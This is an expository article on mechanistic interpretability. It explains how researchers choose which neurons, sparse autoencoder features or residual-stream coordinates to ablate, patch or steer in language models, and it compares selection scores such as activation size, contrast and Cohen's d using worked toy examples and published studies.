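# Choosing which units to intervene on in a language model: single neurons and population-level control

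## Units, interventions and the choices a researcher makes

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its basic methods is intervention, in which a researcher runs a language model on some text, changes a few internal quantities partway through, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Researchers also use interventions to control a model, for example to make it less toxic or more accurate without retraining it. For either purpose, they must first decide which units to change. A unit is any single internal quantity that can be changed on its own, and a mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of them.

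### How neurons write to the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these logits to compute the probabilities of the next token.

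The MLP first expands the residual vector into a longer one and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. A second matrix, the down-projection, then brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector, just before the down-projection, and its value is its activation. As Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, the final matrix multiplication is a plain sum with one term per neuron:

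MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is its write vector, which is the neuron's column of the down-projection. The formula leaves out bias terms and normalisation. The write vectors stay fixed after training, so the input determines only how much each one is scaled. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so it adds almost 37,000 scaled write vectors for every token. Newer models compute the activation as a product of two quantities (a "gated" MLP), but the sum has the same form.

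A toy model has a two-coordinate residual stream and three neurons, A, B and C, whose write vectors are (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 3). On some input their activations are 0.5, 2 and 1, so they write (1, 0), (2, −2) and (0, 3), which add up to (3, 1). The residual stream held (1, 1) before the MLP, so it now holds (4, 2). No layers follow, and the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is the first coordinate minus the second. The margin is therefore 2, and the model answers "Paris".

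A researcher can change several neurons at once by moving along a direction, which is a vector in activation space with one weight for each neuron. For neurons A, B and C, one step along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) raises A by 0.6 and C by 0.8. This adds 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 3) = (1.2, 2.4) to the residual stream, where (2, 0) and (0, 3) are the output weights of A and C. Neuron B on its own is the direction (0, 1, 0), so a single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one coordinate. Researchers can also add a vector directly to the residual stream, without going through any neuron.

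### Why neurons are special, and why they are often messy

Although a neuron is just one direction among infinitely many, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual argument for starting with neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because we could multiply every residual-stream vector by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read those vectors by its inverse, without changing what the model computes. Mixing coordinates in this way before the MLP's nonlinear function would change the result, because that function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes meaningful features of the input more likely to line up with its coordinates during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

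There is some direct evidence that the choice of units matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They kept a small number of units at their true values, set all the others to their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference remained. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, which is computed from the neurons by a single matrix multiplication. A better scoring method reduced the number of neurons needed for a near-perfect match to about 200. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity explains the advantage of neurons. Verb agreement is an especially tidy behaviour, so the result may not extend to messier ones.

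The argument against intervening on single neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a system for explaining such neurons automatically, gives the example of one that responds to causation and to certain uses of prepositions. Elhage and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In their smallest demonstration, a network has to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are usually active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest, but when each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

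This works because an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The drawback is interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks trained on synthetic data and were unsure how much carries over to real models.

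Polysemanticity and superposition often occur together, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes them with a thought experiment. In the first case, 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This is superposition, because the model stores 200 features in 100 neurons. Every neuron is polysemantic, but each feature is represented by exactly one neuron. Zeroing a neuron therefore removes one Python feature without affecting the others, and losing the romance feature hardly matters while the text is code. In the second case, 100 neurons represent 100 features whose directions don't line up with individual neurons. There is no superposition, but every neuron is still polysemantic and every feature involves many neurons, so zeroing one neuron slightly weakens many features and removes none of them.

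Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are another kind of unit. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. Each entry is a feature that can be raised or lower­ed like a neuron. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, but the rewriting is never exact, and whatever the dictionary misses remains as an error term.

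### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers measure the effect of any unit in the same way. They choose a number that summarises the output, such as the margin of "Paris" over "Rome", then set the unit to a new value, let the rest of the computation run, and see how much the number changes. Interventions differ in where the new value comes from. Suppose neuron B in the toy model averages 1.8 over similar questions and is 2.1 on one other question.

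| Change to neuron B | New activation | Residual stream | Margin of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (2, 4) | −2 |
| Mean ablation | 1.8 | (3.8, 2.2) | 1.6 |
| Resampling from the other question | 2.1 | (4.1, 1.9) | 2.2 |
| Steering, by doubling | 4.0 | (6, 0) | 6 |

Zero ablation flips the answer to "Rome", while mean ablation and resampling barely change it. All three results are correct because each method tests something different. Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on the neuron being active at all. Mean ablation tests whether it depends on how this input differs from the average input. Resampling tests something similar, but it uses a value the neuron actually takes on some input instead of an average that may never occur.

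The toy numbers are modelled on a real result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the correct answer's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The group had passed by the usual standards, but when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin did not change. The neurons were nearly constant. Their typical magnitude was about 2.5, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model relied on their steady activity, but nothing suggested that they carried information about a specific capital such as Paris.

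Ablation can also do damage that has little to do with what a unit represents. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes that ablation hurts a model both by removing information and by pushing later layers into states they do not normally enter. When the researchers ablated random halves of the attention units in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation, and 27% with resampling from strings of random characters. Resampling did the most damage of these methods here but was among the least damaging in Yavuz's experiment, where the replacement values came from closely matched questions. Resampling results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the source of the samples. Zero and mean ablation probably had similar effects here because the activations of attention units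 mostly centre on zero, whereas those of Yavuz's MLP neurons were well away from zero.

Patching copies activations from a source input, chosen because it is expected to produce a particular different output. It tests whether the copied values carry the source's content, which is a more specific prediction than ablation can test. Yavuz used two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar", which a model can reach only through "Simba". He recorded 12 selected neurons while Qwen3-1.7B read the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied their values into the run on the two-step question. The model then answered "Simba". In nine of 11 such chains, the answer began with the intermediate step, while patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

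Yavuz reports that patching in values from an unrelated chain also cut the margin, by about 85% in the same model, though the uncertainty around that figure is very wide. Disruption therefore accounts for part of the effect that looks like transplanted content. Better evidence that patching transfers content is that it also raised the score of "Simba", whereas zeroing mostly lowered the score of "Scar".

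Steering changes a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Arora and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by a factor, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 is zero ablation, and 2 doubles the neuron's output. Multiplication cannot activate a neuron that is inactive on the given input, so a researcher who wants to activate it has to add to its value or overwrite it. In the shorter conference version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues point out that ablation and patching are the same operations in diagnosis and in steering, and only the purpose differs.

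### Which units, how many, and what change

Any intervention study has to settle three matters, and they turn out to be hard to keep apart.

Choosing which units to intervene on requires a selector, a rule that gives every unit a score. The score may measure how strongly a unit activates, how consistently it responds across related inputs, or how much the output changes when the unit is changed. The first two take less compute because they need only recorded activations. Measuring effects directly takes a separate run for each unit, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first and then test the units with the highest estimates.

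Researchers also need a cut-off for selecting neurons, and their choices vary so much that "the selected neurons" can mean a dozen units or tens of thousands. Yavuz took 12 neurons because they have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose estimated contribution passed 0.5% of the total output score, which gave 257 neurons for a question about the capital of Texas. *RACE* (2026), which ranks units by consistency, takes the top 1%, 5% or 10%. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, 1% is more than 4,500 neurons and 10% is more than 45,000.

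Finally, the researcher chooses what change to make and how large to make it. It is better to state the size relative to the norm of the residual stream than as a raw number, because that norm typically grows through the layers. An addition that overwhelms an early layer may therefore be negligible in a late one.

The choice of intervention also affects which units are selected. Yavuz found nearly constant neurons because he scored neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Those neurons would have ranked near the bottom if he had scored them by resampling their activations from other capital questions. The random control did not reveal the problem because zeroing random neurons has little effect, whatever the selected neurons represent.

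### Signalling without causing

A unit signals a property when an observer can tell from its activation whether the property is present, and it causes a behaviour when changing the unit changes the behaviour. A unit can signal a property without causing the related behaviour. If the toy model had a neuron D that fired only on questions about France, with the write vector (1, 1), its activation would perfectly indicate the topic. But its write would raise both coordinates equally, so steering it by any amount would leave the margin between "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged. In a real model, a later layer may also cancel a neuron's write, which is why Zhang and colleagues treat strong activation only as a first screen.

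Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested for this gap in four open models that answered medical questions (*Readable but Not Controllable*). They trained a simple linear classifier on the neurons of one layer, read just before the answer begins, to predict whether the answer would be false. Given one false and one correct answer, the classifier ranked the false one as riskier between 77% and 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering the neurons associated with false answers shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Stronger steering did not help, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

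This is good evidence against the method of finding the neurons that best predict an error and turning them up or down. It is weaker evidence that nothing in those models controls such errors, because the interventions acted mainly on a single layer and some of the datasets contained fewer than 50 false answers to test on. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), another study of false answers, draws a similarly limited conclusion, that the neurons it selected are a compact way to read the information and that other neurons carry it too.

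By contrast, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that switching off only seven to nine neurons, selected for their association with false answers, significantly lowered accuracy in both models tested. Switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the effect. So neurons selected this way can have causal effects. But if their main function were to produce false answers, we would expect switching them off to raise accuracy.

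A neuron can also affect a model's answer without indicating what that answer is. In Yavuz's capital-city example, the answer depended on certain neurons, but their activations barely varied between questions and so didn't reveal which capital was at issue. A method that selects neurons by what their activations reveal would miss them. An ablation that has no effect also doesn't prove that a unit had no role, since earlier studies cited by Yavuz found that later parts of a model compensated for parts that researchers had removed.

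## Ranking units by activation size

The quickest way to choose units is to run the model on some text, record every activation, and keep the units with the largest values. Zhang and colleagues call this magnitude analysis. It requires no training, but it depends heavily on the text, because units that matter for a behaviour have small activations when the text doesn't elicit it. Researchers measure activation size in several ways, and the resulting rankings can differ completely.

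### The scores and what they cost

Let aᵢ(t) be the activation of neuron i at token t, and let N be the number of tokens recorded. The common scores are:

- Mean activation: (1/N) Σₜ aᵢ(t)
- Mean absolute activation: (1/N) Σₜ |aᵢ(t)|
- Maximum: the largest |aᵢ(t)| over all tokens
- Difference of means: mean activation on target inputs minus mean activation on comparison inputs
- Write size: RMS(aᵢ) × ‖wᵢ‖, where RMS is the square root of the mean squared activation and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the write vector

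Write size is closely related to Wanda, a score used for pruning, which means deleting the weights a model needs least. Wanda multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the RMS of its input. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole unit by adding up the Wanda scores of the weights that feed into it, Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| × RMS(Xⱼ). This sum measures what goes into the unit. Adding up the scores of the weights in a neuron's write vector instead gives write size, with the vector's length measured as a sum of absolute values.

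All of these scores take little compute because they need only ordinary forward passes and one or two running totals per neuron. The same passes can supply every score, though the difference of means also needs a second set of texts. Eswar and colleagues computed their scores on 128 passages of at most 128 tokens each, using less than 15 minutes of GPU time per model.

Four imaginary neurons show how much the rankings can differ. Each has four recorded activations on target inputs and four on comparison inputs. Neuron G's write vector has length 4, and the other neurons' write vectors have length 1. Every score except the difference of means uses only the target inputs.

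| Neuron | Target | Comparison | Mean | Mean absolute | Maximum | Difference of means | Write size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| F | 0, 0, 0, 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | **16** | **4** | 8 |
| G | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | **10.2** |
| H | −6, 6, −6, 6 | −6, 6, −6, 6 | 0 | **6** | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Every neuron ranks first on at least one score. A researcher would probably want G, since its activation is reliably higher on the target inputs, but G ranks first only because its write vector is long.

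### Why size is a sensible first guess

A neuron adds aᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, so its write is proportional to its activation. A neuron at zero writes nothing, and zeroing it changes nothing. If no layers follow, we can also say exactly how much a neuron contributes to the output. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that the output measure reads. The contribution is then

aᵢ × (wᵢ · u)

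and it can never exceed the length of the write times the length of u. Size therefore sets a ceiling on a neuron's direct effect, which makes it reasonable to look at large writes first.

The formula also shows that size leaves out the angle between the write vector and u. In the toy model of the previous section, u is (1, −1) for the margin of "Paris" over "Rome". Neuron C has the longest write vector, with length 3, and it lowers the margin by 3. Neuron B's is slightly shorter, at about 2.8, but it points in the same direction as u and raises the margin by 4.

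### How size misleads

Neuron E has a large activation on every input. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at a constant value is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, so a neuron like E already works as a bias term. Zeroing it may do real damage, as with the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found, but we can't learn from that damage what distinguishes one input from another.

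If a neuron's usual activation is not zero, it would make more sense to measure the size of its activation from that usual value. Pochinkov and colleagues provide some support for this. When they replaced the activations of randomly chosen attention units in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, setting each unit to its most common value did the least damage. Setting units to their mean or to zero did only slightly more, as one would expect, since most of these units centre on zero.

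Units that are always large also make selectors harder to test. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares several ways of choosing neurons by ablating each chosen set and measuring how much the model's prediction error rises. One method excludes neurons that are large "only because of where they stand", and it produced the smaller effect at every stage of training examined. The paper's explanation is that "ablation rewards size". A selector that favours large units will score well on an ablation test even if those units have little to do with the property of interest.

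Using the same number of random units as a control does not solve this, since most random units have smaller activations. In one study, Yavuz included high-activation neurons with low estimated effect among his controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which ablates SAE features, matches the amount removed. It adds features to the control set in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the selected features. If ablating the selected features still does more damage, the size of their contribution alone can't be the reason.

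One input accounts for neuron F's entire average. The maximum is even more sensitive to a single input, since by definition it depends on one token. Averages can also make a useful unit look unimportant. A feature that fires strongly on 1% of tokens has a low mean, but it may be the specialised unit a researcher is looking for. One response is to combine strength with frequency. Zhang and colleagues describe ReasonScore, which measures how strongly and how often an SAE feature fires when a model reaches words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". Its developers used it to find features related to uncertainty and exploratory thinking.

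Comparisons between layers are unreliable too, because the residual stream typically grows with depth. A unit that writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 200 changes it proportionally less than one that writes a vector of length 1 into a stream of length 10, yet it ranks higher on raw size. Eswar and colleagues found that rankings by weight size and by Wanda favoured late layers, while methods that estimate effects on the output favoured early and middle ones. Later in the study, they replaced raw scores with percentile ranks within each layer. This removes the scale problem, but a researcher who then picks the top 1% by percentile takes the same share of units from every layer, even if the behaviour depends almost entirely on two or three.

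The hardest problem is that later layers may not use a large write, or may cancel it. Cancellation can also happen within a layer. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, 5, and exactly opposite write vectors. Both rank near the top, but their writes sum to zero. Zeroing both has no effect, but zeroing only one leaves the other's write uncancelled and may disrupt the model badly. Wanda summed over a unit has a related problem with inputs, because it adds absolute values and so inputs that cancel each other still increase the score.

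### What contrast sets and standardisation repair

Subtracting activations on a comparison set works well for units whose activations are always large, such as E and H, which both drop to zero in the table. Zhang and colleagues describe researchers who applied this to style by comparing neurons' average activations on positive and negative texts. The researchers took the neurons that were much more active on one style as candidates to switch off when rewriting a sentence in the other.

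But a contrast removes only what the two sets share. If the target texts are also longer or more formal, the difference of means selects neurons that respond to length or formality as readily as neurons for the intended property. The contrast also doesn't correct the ranking of F, whose one extreme activation has no counterpart in the comparison set, or put activations from different layers on a common scale.

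Dividing each neuron's difference by its typical variation within the two sets helps with both. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies its variation by ten, so the ratio stays the same. F's score falls to about 0.8 because its one extreme value makes its variation large, and G's score rises to 4. But the division can also give high ranks to neurons whose activations barely change. A neuron that averages 1.01 on target inputs and 1.00 on comparison inputs, with a typical variation of 0.002, scores 5 and outranks G, although its write changes by only 1%.

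Neither repair helps when later layers don't use a unit's output or cancel it. Both rely only on the recorded activations, which don't show what the rest of the model does with them.

### Disabling the most active units

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested activation size directly in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, comparing it with random choice and with a score based on connections between units. The units they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. Zeroing one removes everything earlier layers have written to that coordinate, which is a much broader intervention than silencing a single MLP neuron.

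To measure connections, they recorded each unit's activation on every token and computed the correlation between every pair of units in a layer. A unit with many strong correlations is a hub. In the two smallest models, they picked the 50 strongest hubs by averaging over a large body of web text. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs on every individual text.

They then zeroed 1% of the units in the middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models, at every token, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. That 1% is about nine units in the smallest model and about 51 in the largest.

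| Units disabled | Drop in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | Under 1% |
| Most active | At least 20% |
| Most connected | 45.4% (0.5B), 57.5% (1.5B), 61.6% (3B), 66.6% (7B), 69.8% (14B) |

Ranking by activation size clearly finds units that matter to the models' performance, but ranking by connectedness finds units that do more damage when disrupted, at every model size. Connectedness also found the more damaging units when the researchers asked LLaVA, a model that accepts images, to count objects in pictures. The larger drops in larger models may not mean much, because a model that starts with a higher score can fall further before it reaches chance.

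The random units were not matched to the active units in activation size, so part of the gap between them may reflect how much of the residual stream each intervention removed. The damage was also general, with the model failing exams in every subject, so the result doesn't tell us whether units with large activations would be useful for controlling a particular behaviour. Many of the hubs are the same on every text, which suggests that they support processing in general.

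Zheng and colleagues also tested removing the units that seemed least important. After they zeroed the least connected 25% of units in a middle layer of the 1.5B model, it still scored over 51% on MMLU. When they used Wanda to choose the units instead, it scored 30%, not far above guessing. So ranking by size can misplace the least important units as well as the most important ones. Mean absolute activation also does poorly at identifying the least important units in Eswar and colleagues' comparison of selectors.

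### Choosing SAE features by activation difference

Ranking by activation size suits SAE features better, since each is meant to respond to one thing. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used the difference of means to find features associated with a language, then strengthened them to improve a model's performance in that language.

They took 500 sentences translated into every language under study and ran them through Gemma-3-12B-it, an open model from Google. For each language, they averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence and then over the sentences, so that longer sentences did not count for more. They then subtracted the feature's average over the other languages and kept the three features with the largest absolute differences. They used the SAE's decoder to turn these three differences into a single vector, which they added to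 the residual stream after the last layer, at the final token of the prompt. They tuned the vector's strength for each language on separate questions.

| Task | Options | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 2 | 54.5% | 65.8% | 11.3 (8.1 to 14.5) |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 3 | 45.6% | 49.8% | 4.1 (1.7 to 6.4) |
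| PAWS-X (whether two sentences mean the same) | 2 | 54.8% | 62.6% | 7.8 (6.7 to 9.0) |

Each figure is an average over five or nine languages. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same method gained 3.3 points on XCOPA.

These are sizeable gains from three features, but steering after the last layer can improve the model's answers in only a limited way. The model answers with a letter, and only a normalisation and the output matrix remain after that layer. The added vector is the same for every question in a language, so it raises or lowers each letter's score by a fixed amount regardless of the question. The normalisation then rescales all the letters' scores together, which can't change which is highest. Steering here can therefore raise accuracy only by correcting a general bias towards certain letters. The starting scores on the two-option tasks are consistent with such a bias, as they are barely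 above the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and Koehn got a slightly larger gain on XCOPA's tuning questions by steering at layer 6, where later layers can do more with the added vector, but their main results come from the last layer. On maths problems that required a written-out answer, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

Wang and Koehn also applied the same selection rule to raw coordinates of the residual stream. On PAWS-X, three coordinates raised accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 7.8 for three SAE features. This suggests that the type of unit matters even when the selection rule is the same. However, the two steering vectors may have differed in length, and they did not test randomly chosen SAE features.

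Their comparison between languages did not control for script. When they rewrote the Chinese XCOPA questions in the Latin alphabet, the three selected features fell to 2%, 40% and 42% of their original activation. They caution that this also changes how the text is tokenized, but features for "Chinese" evidently respond largely to how Chinese is written.

The size of a feature's difference was also a poor guide to its usefulness. Removing the top-ranked feature from the steering vector lowered average XCOPA accuracy by 0.25 points, while removing the second-ranked one lowered it by 1.25. The top feature's small average effect combines large changes in opposite directions, including a 7.25-point drop in Thai and a 10.5-point rise in Estonian when it was removed.

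## Ranking units by consistency across inputs

An average can rank a neuron that fires once, very strongly, like F in the previous section, above one that responds moderately every time. Consistency scores are meant to do the opposite, by favoring units that respond similarly across inputs that share a property, such as being Python code or mentioning Barack Obama. Most take little more computation than scores based on response size. But they combine the strength of a response with its variation in different ways, and small changes to the formula can reverse the ranking.

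### Three neurons on six inputs

Suppose three imaginary neurons, J, K and L, respond to six inputs as follows.

| Neuron | Responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | **2.0** | 4.90 | 0.4 |
| K | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| L | 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.00063 | **15.8** |

The standard deviation measures how far the responses typically lie from their mean. The squared distances of K's responses from their mean add up to 0.10. Dividing by five (one fewer than the number of inputs) gives 0.02, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.141.

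Most researchers would want K, but neither score ranks it first. The mean ranks J first because of a single input. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the responses, as the previous section explained, so it ranks L first for being extremely regular, even though L's responses are 100 times weaker than K's. If the write vectors of K and L have the same length, L barely changes the residual stream.

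A good consistency score therefore has to penalise J for its variation without rewarding L for being almost silent.

### How often a neuron fires

The simplest scores count how often a neuron fires and ignore how strongly. P(c) is the share of tokens in inputs of class c at which the neuron's value is above zero. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) calculated P(c) for recordings of speech expressing different emotions. Ranking by P(c) alone favours neurons that fire often on every class, since a neuron that fires on 80% of tokens regardless of emotion also fires on 80% of angry ones.

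Activation probability entropy, usually abbreviated to LAPE, measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is spread over the classes. It first turns the frequencies into shares, p(c) = P(c) / Σ P(c′), and then computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is highest when a neuron fires equally often for every class and zero when it fires for only one, so researchers select the neurons with the lowest entropy. Entropy doesn't show which class a neuron favors, so Zhao and colleagues used each neuron's firing frequencies to assign it to an emotion.

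They also tested two scores based on differences in frequency. One is the distance between the neuron's frequency for an emotion and its average frequency across all emotions. The other is the gap between its highest frequency and the next highest. Three hypothetical neurons show how these scores differ from entropy.

| Firing frequency for four emotions | Entropy | Distance from average | Gap to next highest |
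|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.07 | **0.30** | **0.40** |
| 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | **0** | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Entropy selects the third neuron, which hardly ever fires and may have done so for one emotion by chance. Entropy has the same problem as L, because dividing by the total frequency discards how often the neuron fires. The two differences keep that information and select the second neuron. Zhao and colleagues also found that switching off the neurons selected by the differences had much more emotion-specific effects than switching off those selected by entropy.

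Counting how often a neuron fires also has a drawback in gated MLPs, where the activation is the product of a gate and a second quantity. Zhao and colleagues recorded only the gate. A positive gate doesn't determine the sign of the second quantity, so a neuron could count as firing on every angry recording while writing in opposite directions on different recordings.

### Telling two sets of inputs apart

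Another approach treats each neuron as a classifier and measures how well its activation separates target inputs from comparison inputs. Average precision measures this using only the order of the activations. A researcher sorts the inputs from highest activation to lowest. For each target, they calculate the share of targets among the inputs up to and including that one, then they average those shares. If the order is target, target, comparison, target, comparison, comparison, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. The score is 1 when every target ranks above every comparison input.

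One extreme activation can't dominate this score, since it only moves one input to the top of the list. But the score doesn't measure the size of the difference between activations, so a neuron that is always at 0.0101 on targets and 0.0100 on comparison inputs also scores 1. The score also depends on the proportion of inputs that are targets. A neuron that ranks inputs at random will score around 0.5 if half are targets but close to 0.1 if only a tenth are, so scores from data sets with different proportions aren't comparable.

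Cohen's d uses the activations themselves. It is the standardised difference from the previous section, where it gave neuron G a score of 4:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neuron's means on the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. Welch's t has the same numerator but also takes account of the number of inputs in each set, n₁ and n₂:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

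Cohen's d estimates how far apart the two sets of activations are, while t measures how confident we can be that their means differ. If both sets contain n inputs, then t = d × √(n/2). A neuron with a d of only 0.1 has a t of 0.5 with 50 inputs per set and a t of 5 with 5,000. Since researchers usually call a t above about 2 significant, almost any difference becomes significant with enough data.

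This matters only if the researcher selects neurons with a threshold. When the two sets are the same size, √(n/2) is the same for every neuron, so t and d rank the neurons in the same order, and the top 1% by either score are the same neurons.

One selector based on Welch's t comes from neuroscience. Researchers locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this contrast to 18 language models and selected the units with the highest t, up to 1% of the total. Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. Using similar contrasts for reasoning and social inference, they found specialised units in only some of the models.

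The ablation shows that the selected units matter for language, but the contrast is broad. Sentences differ from lists of made-up words in grammar, meaning and how familiar their tokens are, so a unit that responds to any of these differences can get a high t.

### Thresholds that select too much

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on an imitation written by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly. With about 155 passages in each set, an effect size (d) of only 0.22 is enough to reach significance. The paper's figures call for some caution, since it gives the largest d as 1.4 in the text and 3.12 in a table. But even if the count is right, a significance test that 83% of neurons pass does little to narrow down which ones to intervene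 on.

A threshold on d doesn't have this problem with sample size, but it can also select far too many neurons. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons related to the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. For each trait, they collected 1,000 pairs of texts, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level, and computed d from the neurons' activations at the last token. They used a threshold of 0.8, which statisticians conventionally call a large effect.

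| Neurons with d above 0.8 in either direction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 12 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five traits | 28.9% | 39.8% |
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |

Raising the threshold to 1.0 still left 30% and 39% of the neurons for openness. It's unlikely that so many neurons are specific to personality. Many probably respond to other differences between the texts, such as vocabulary or punctuation.

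Zheng, Yang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, which keeps only neurons whose difference in means is among the largest 0.5%. In Llama, this left roughly 70 neurons per layer. The size criterion thus accounts for nearly all of the reduction, while d mainly removes neurons with large but unreliable differences, such as J.

Combining size with d excludes inconsistent neurons only if neurons have to pass both tests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses both measures to compare activations on harmful and harmless questions. The first test selects neurons whose difference in means is more than two standard deviations above the layer's average difference. A neuron that activates extremely strongly on one harmful question can pass this test, so the paper adds a second test, a d above 1.0. But the final set contains every neuron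 that passes either test. A neuron like J can still be selected on size alone, so the second test adds consistent neurons without removing inconsistent ones.

### The entity-cell score

Combining strength and consistency in one formula avoids needing two thresholds. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) did this to look for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation. They gave each model short prompts about the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name.

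They first standardised each activation using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on 399 prompts that weren't about particular entities, z = (a − μ)/σ. They then scored each neuron by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

and took the neuron with the highest score as the candidate for that entity. Their formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

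The score multiplies the size of the mean by the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so the mean counts twice. If we apply it directly to the responses of our three neurons, J scores 4/4.90 = 0.8, K scores 1/0.141 = 7.1 and L scores 0.0001/0.00063 = 0.16. K now ranks first, as we wanted.

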